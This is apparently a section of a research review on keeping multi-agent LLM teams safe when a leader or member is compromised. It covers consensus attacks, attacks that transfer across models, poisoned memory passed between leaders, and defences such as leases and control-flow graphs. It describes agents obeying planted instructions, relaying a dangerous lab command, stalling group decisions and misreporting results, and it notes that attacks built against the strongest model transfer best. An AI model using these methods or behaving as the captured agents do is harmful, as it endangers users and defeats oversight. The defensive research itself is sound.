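The last row shows that using a stronger model doesn't fix confidence-weighted voting. GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem when working alone, but abandoned most of its correct answers after receiving messages from lying agents.

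Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of this damage, but the strong agents in these four tests would have done slightly better without communicating. Weaker agents benefited more. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with smaller open models, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42 to 55 per cent and the strong agents' from 68 to 72. The method also needs many calls to a language model. With n agents and T rounds, it makes n(1 + 2T) calls, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

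Lee and colleagues criticise leader-based systems because several bad leaders in a row force burdensome re-elections. They also object that DecentLLMs becomes unreliable when evaluators' scores vary widely, and that it requires every evaluator to hear from every writer. Jo's own results support the point about varying scores. But Lee and colleagues describe the geometric median as a geometric mean, which is a different calculation. Their experiments also compare Self-Anchored Consensus only with confidence-weighted voting, so they don't show whether it would outperform DecentLLMs.

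Self-Anchored Consensus also depends on language models judging answers well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent overconfident in a wrong answer may discard the correct ones. The attackers never changed their behaviour, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against wrong answers written to earn high scores.

The method can't simply be added to a team with an orchestrator, because its guarantees require a well-connected network in which every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours. Workers that communicate only with the orchestrator have one neighbour each. Even with F = 1, a worker that distrusts the orchestrator's message would discard the only message it receives.

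### Groups that never finish

An attacker may only want to stop a group from reaching a decision. Berdoz and colleagues studied this using a task in which almost any decision was acceptable. Each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group has to agree on one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number, explains its choice to everyone and votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds.

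With no attackers, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Across both models, success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. A program that always took the smallest number would have succeeded every time after one exchange of messages.

Warnings about attackers made agreement harder. Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement in 75.4 per cent of runs when their instructions contained no warning, but in 59.1 per cent when they were warned that attackers might be present, although none were. Telling agents to suspect their leader might hinder a team in the same way.

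Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. In most failures the groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number.

The hostile agents could read the discussion and adapt their arguments to it, but the attacker couldn't move to other agents. The hostile agents were ordinary models instructed to disrupt, and a model trained to disrupt might do more damage. Any captured agent may be able to stop a leaderless discussion by talking, whereas in a system with a single leader, an attacker has to find and silence that leader to stop the work. Counting votes in ordinary software, with a deadline and a fixed rule for what happens next, would remove much of a captured agent's power to stop a leaderless discussion.

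### How close these studies come to a real test

| Study | Attacker | Could the attacker choose new targets? | Did anyone attack a leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschla and colleagues | None | No | No |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | None | No | No |
| Jo | Writers with altered answers, evaluators with false scores | No | Only in simulated comparisons |
| Zheng and colleagues | Weaker models | No | No, but a weak model sometimes held the centre |
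| Lee and colleagues | Agents with wrong answers and false confidence | No | No |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agents told to prevent agreement | No, but they adapted their messages | No |

The election studies are reasonable evidence that agents shouldn't choose their leader by discussion, at least with the models tested. They provide little evidence about how a team would perform under a leader chosen by lottery. For delayed selection, Jo's experiment and the science questions in Del Giudice and colleagues' study show that a group can pick one agent's finished answer after several have done the work. In both, the agents answered questions, which has no effect on the outside world until the group chooses. None of these studies tests hiding a leader. Removing family labels conceals which model an agent runs on, but not whether it is in charge.

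None of the studies included a handover either, in which one agent takes over another's half-finished task, along with its memory and permissions, while an attacker looks for the new leader.

A direct trial could use a team like the one that collects river records. A program could play the attacker. It would read the agents' traffic, choose a target, wait for a set takeover time and then give the target hostile instructions. The experimenters would run the same tasks four ways, with a permanent orchestrator, a public lottery, a hidden leader or delayed selection. They would record how often harm occurred, how many tasks the team finished and how many tokens it used. By the usual statistical standards, about 80 runs of each version would be enough to distinguish a 40 per cent rate of harm from 20 per cent.

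## When does replacing the leader fail to remove the attacker?

Replacing a leader removes the attacker only if the new leader is free of whatever compromised the old one. The new leader may have the same weakness or inherit a memory that contains the attack. The old leader may also still have working permissions, and the new leader cannot take back e-mails or payments the old one already sent. Each problem has a partial remedy, but most of these remedies slow the team down or discard some of its work.

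### Candidates with the same weakness

Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against any one candidate for leader. If five candidates run on the same model with the same instructions, an attack that works on one may work on all of them, so the chance of losing all five could also be 20 per cent. If their weaknesses are independent, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

Real candidates are probably in between. The last column of the table assumes that 5 per cent of attacks work on every candidate, perhaps because all five rely on the same forged file, and that the candidates are otherwise independent. Each candidate is still compromised 20 per cent of the time overall.

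| Outcome | Identical candidates | Independent candidates | Independent, except for a 5% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fall | 20% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| At least three fall | 20% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| At least one falls | 20% | 67% | 60% |
| A leader drawn at random has fallen | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Mixing models therefore doesn't change the chance that a randomly drawn leader is captured. It helps when several candidates must agree before a dangerous step, because a captured majority becomes much rarer. If one term under a captured leader is enough to cause the harm and every candidate gets a turn, five identical candidates are safer than five independent ones. Even a small shared weakness limits the benefit of mixing. In the last column, it keeps the chance that every candidate is captured at 5 per cent or more, however many models are added.

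Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much the weaknesses of three models differ. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model tries to make another break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. The attacking model gets up to 15 attempts and can read the reply to each before writing the next, while the defending model starts fresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

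The attackers' first attempts almost never worked. Within 15 attempts, they beat Opus in 7.9 per cent of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5 per cent and Gemini in 16.8 per cent. The differences were much larger in some scenarios. Jain and colleagues repeated the two most striking scenarios with 60 contests per defending model.

| What the attacker wanted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
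| A secret from the current session | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Acceptance of a false claim of authority | 0% | 2% | 43% |

The same contrast appeared in a later test with a single attacking model. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the first results differed widely, so most other tasks would probably show smaller gaps. Newer versions of the three models may also have different weaknesses.

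Mixing models seems more useful for approving steps than for choosing a leader. If a team drew its leader at random from these three models, the figures above imply that the attacker would get the secret 22 per cent of the time and have a false claim accepted 15 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.4 alone, those rates would be 10 and 2 per cent. If two of the three models had to approve a step, and their failures were independent, the rates would fall further, to 7.5 and 0.7 per cent.

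The contests also give some evidence of how independent the failures are. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attacks unchanged. The attacks worked 67.2 per cent of the time against the model that had originally failed and 11.8 per cent of the time against the other two models. An attacker who has spent a term learning to mislead one leader would therefore lose much of that effort if the next leader ran on a different model.

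That average combines very different results in the two directions. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Other experiments have found a similar pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked on other vulnerable models 25 to 64 per cent of the time.

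An attacker who wants to be able to take over every candidate leader should therefore develop the attack against the strongest one. Adding weaker models to the team does little to stop such an attack, and it gives the attacker an easier target whenever a weaker model is drawn as leader. The best mix is probably a few models of similar strength that fail in different scenarios.

A replacement leader that runs a different model may still read the same poisoned input. *NameTrap* (2026), which studies misleading names planted in program code, found that names made with one model often misled others. Forged data, such as a fake river record, is even harder to guard against, because a model can handle it reasonably and still reach the wrong answer. Candidates for leader would need separate sources as well as separate models, for instance by downloading the records from two archives and comparing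 them. They may also share the software that runs them, the tools they call or the machine that hosts them, and a flaw in any of these can expose every candidate, whatever model it uses.

### Memory that carries the attack to the next leader

The new leader needs the old one's record of the task, and an attacker may have written part of it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document can enter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. No benchmark in the 116 papers Chu reviewed tested attacks that build up from one session to the next, so there is very little evidence on how often a handover would pass such an attack to the new leader.

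Harmful instructions can also remain in the workers after the leader is replaced. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory staffed by seven agents, including a manager and an agent that operated the laboratory robot. They sent a harmful instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if the robot received a dangerous command.

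With no defence, this happened in 23.3 per cent of 180 simulations. In one example, the first agent passed the instruction to a colleague, who reported it to the manager as an urgent new task, and the manager then told the robot's operator to prepare. The attacker never contacted the manager. Replacing the manager then would have left two workers still pursuing the harmful task and ready to report it to the next manager. The agents also reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a search for the original text would have missed the later versions.

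Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. One was a warning in each agent's instructions, and the other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. Each came in a passive form, in which the agent only refuses, and an active form, in which it also tries to stop the attack from spreading. To see whether the defences made agents less willing to follow harmless requests, they measured how often agents still followed odd but harmless ones.

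| Defence | Simulations without the dangerous command | Harmless odd requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings made agents much less cooperative, while the false memories barely reduced cooperation. These models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The trade-off probably still matters for a handover, because a new leader that distrusts everything unusual may reject genuine parts of its predecessor's record. A team could give each new leader a false memory of this kind at almost no expense, but in these tests the active version still let through one attack in ten.

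An attacker may also influence what the group of agents treats as normal. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied 12 agents that decided whether to send a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They met in random pairs, and each remembered only its last five meetings. Their instructions rewarded them for making the same choice as their partner. Some agents then became attackers that always dismissed the alert.

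When six of the 12 agents were attackers, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert was about 69 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in groups with no attackers. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents chose to dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row. All eight groups with six attackers reached this state within 60 rounds. So did one of eight groups with no attackers, so crossing the threshold doesn't prove there was an attack.

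After capture, Magistrali and Shani tried three remedies, each in four groups. They replaced the attackers with new agents that had empty memories, turned the attackers into honest agents that kept memories from the captured period, or removed the attackers without replacing them. The average probability of dismissal returned to between 52 and 55 per cent under all three. The groups whose attackers were removed were all captured again about 50 rounds later, but Magistrali and Shani watched them for longer than the others, so the results don't show which remedy is best. In a separate test of replacement, the final average was almost the same whether the attack had lasted five rounds or 30.

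This recovery is encouraging, but it probably depended heavily on the agents' short memories. Each agent had two meetings per round on average, so it replaced all five of its memories in about two and a half rounds. The groups left the captured state after three to nine rounds. An orchestrator's record isn't overwritten this way, because the leader needs the plan and earlier results until the task is finished. A planted entry will stay there until someone deletes it.

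A clean restart, in which the new leader receives only the user's original request, is the most thorough way to remove the attack, but it also discards all the work so far. If a task takes an hour and each leader's 20-minute term begins with a clean restart, the team never finishes. The attack may also return if the new leader downloads the same poisoned file.

A clean restart also erases what the team has learned about the attacker. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in 57.4 per cent of contests when the defending model started afresh at each attempt, and in 31.5 per cent when it kept its memory of earlier attempts. The test covered three scenarios, with 54 contests under each condition. A team that restarts its leaders should therefore store its record of suspected attacks outside them, ideally in a form that can't carry instructions.

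A checked summary loses less. Ordinary software copies the user's request from the original, and the old leader fills in a short form. In the river example, the form might hold the file's location, a fingerprint that shows whether the file has changed, the column names and the programs already run. The form has no space for free text from web pages or error messages. The new leader, or a worker that the old one didn't choose, then checks each entry against its source.

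The form leaves out the old leader's reasoning, including its doubts about a source and the approaches it rejected, so the new leader may repeat some mistakes. The checks can confirm that the file is the one the web surfer downloaded, but not that its contents are true. Telling the new leader to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it may help a little. A paragraph with this kind of instruction cut the attack success rate from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent across six of Jain and colleagues' scenarios. It stopped every attack in two scenarios based on false authority, but had no effect on the theft of secrets.

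Checking takes time at each handover, so terms short enough to end before a takeover succeeds lose a large share of their time to it. If each handover takes 2 minutes, it uses up 10 per cent of a 20-minute term and a third of a 6-minute one.

The team could also save copies of its record and return to one from before the attack. If it saves a copy every 10 minutes and discovers a planted entry 35 minutes after the entry arrived, it loses between 35 and 45 minutes of work. It also has to know when the entry arrived, because if it guesses too late a time, it may restore a copy that already contains the entry.

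### Permissions that outlast the term

When a term ends, the old leader may still hold passwords, access to online services and a key for signing orders. The simplest protection is to make these permissions expire unless the holder keeps renewing them, an arrangement engineers call a lease. A deposed leader then loses its authority even if nobody can contact it.

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, describes a system of this kind for computing clusters, where AI agents start large scientific simulations. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind it. A group of coordinators, which are ordinary programs and not language models, decides who may act. With four coordinators, a lease works as follows:

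1. A supervising program runs beside each agent or simulation and sends the coordinators a signed message about once a second. A small hardware device holds the signing key and reports whether anyone has tampered with it.
2. If the device reports no tampering, the coordinators grant a short lease, which lasted 6 or 10 seconds in most of the tests. At least three of the four must sign the decision.
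3. The supervisor counts the lease from the moment it sent its message, minus a safety margin. The lease therefore runs out on the supervisor's side before it could run out on the coordinators' side.
4. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the program until it gets a new one. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the program and the coordinators permanently expel it.

In Metere's system, the coordinators start a new numbered period and cancel every existing lease whenever the membership or the rules change. The system has no rotating orchestrator, but an agent team could treat each handover as such a change. The old leader could then no longer renew its leader permissions, and its orders would carry an outdated number.

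The leases worked as intended in Metere's tests. When two of the four coordinators stopped, the other two could not approve anything, and all 16 simulation processes paused 3.2 seconds later. They resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators returned. In another test, two conspiring coordinators signed conflicting decisions, and the others used those signatures to expel them. When two conspirators instead refused to approve any honest decision, all work stopped. The coordinators never reached two conflicting decisions, but an attacker who can silence two of them can halt all work for as long as they stay silent.

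All of these tests ran on a single computer, so they provide little evidence about slow or unreliable networks. Short leases can also interrupt honest work. In one run, about 28 programs tried to renew their leases at the same moment through a device that could make only 20 signatures a second, and eight of them paused for about a second.

A lease doesn't help if the attacker has copied a key that the workers still accept. To prevent this, each leader could use a new key that is valid for one term. The old leader shouldn't approve its successor's key, because a captured leader would approve the attacker's. A quorum of the other agents' software could approve it instead. Hardware that prevents copying, as suggested for the lottery keys, would also help. Metere's system gives each process its own key or one held by the machine's device, and relies on expulsion rather than regular replacement.

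Orders the old leader has already given are easy to overlook. An early version of Metere's system paused an agent but not the simulation it had started, because the pause signal didn't reach that program. The repaired version pauses everything the agent has started. An agent team would also have to cancel scheduled jobs and queued messages, and close any accounts the old leader opened with outside services. Those services may not recognise the team's leases, in which case someone has to revoke the account passwords separately.

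A misled leader can keep renewing its lease. In one of Metere's tests, 16 agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, and four of them received planted orders to start forbidden jobs. Three of the four tried to obey, but all 16 kept their leases because the supervisors, like the checksums in the electricity-grid design, detect only tampering. Someone who controls the account under which a simulation runs can also stop its supervisor, and the simulation then keeps running without a lease.

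### Harm within a single term

Expiring permissions don't help if the leader emails out the records in its first minute. The team has to limit what a leader can do while it is legitimately in charge. Attackers have evaded checks that only read messages for signs of an attack, so it is safer to restrict the actions a message can lead to.

One such restriction is control-flow integrity, a term from software security meaning that a program can only follow paths its designers have allowed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the idea to agent teams. A team has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A web page or downloaded file may influence which planned branch the team takes, but it can't add a new one.

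ControlValve applies this to calls between agents. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), it works in two stages. Before the task starts, a language model uses trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted calls and writes plain-language rules for each. During the task, ordinary software checks every call against the graph. If the call is in the graph, a language model then judges whether its content and context obey the rules.

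In the river example, there are 12 possible transitions between the four workers if none acts twice in a row. The task needs only four of these: web surfer to file surfer, file surfer to coder, coder to code executor, and code executor back to coder if the program crashes. Suppose the web surfer returns a planted error report with advice to run a program immediately. The graph doesn't include a transition from the web surfer to the code executor, so the software blocks it however persuasive the report is.

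The attacker could still try to get the coder to write a hostile program, because the path from coder to code executor has to stay open. Only the plain-language rules can stop this, and the language model that judges them may make mistakes. The graph may also allow too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that a rule that is too loose leaves a gap for the whole task. A graph that is too strict blocks legitimate work, for example when the archive has moved and the team needs an extra search.

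If each new leader drew up its own graph, a captured leader could permit any action, and a misled one might add the attacker's path to the graph. The graph should therefore come from the user's original request and stay in software that no leader can edit. Changing it partway through the task could require approval from a quorum or the user.

Some actions are simple enough to check without a language model. Metere's system includes a gate that checks each command an agent uses to start a job against a fixed policy. In the tests, the policy let agents run one approved program on one processor. The gate refused any command that it couldn't fully interpret. Over five runs, it blocked all 24 launches that came from planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. The planted instructions were fixed texts that called for obviously forbidden jobs, so the result is weaker evidence of how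 well the gate would stop an attacker who searches for a command it misreads.

The gate also cannot detect whether a permitted job is the right one. In the most successful run of the main test, only five of the 16 agents reported a result within 1 per cent of what their own simulation had produced. Most of the agents that got it wrong had not been attacked, but a captured leader could misreport a result in the same way without breaking any rule.

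When a team can't judge an action in advance, it can limit how much of it a leader can do per term. If a leader can read at most 100 private records per term, an attacker who holds four terms out of 20 can read no more than 400, even if the database contains a million. The cap spreads the loss over several terms, so rotation can limit it, but it doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as sending a password. For those actions, the team can require approval from several candidates or impose a fixed delay, as delayed selection does with plans. A 10-minute delay on outgoing email helps only if someone notices the problem within 10 minutes, and it also delays every legitimate message.
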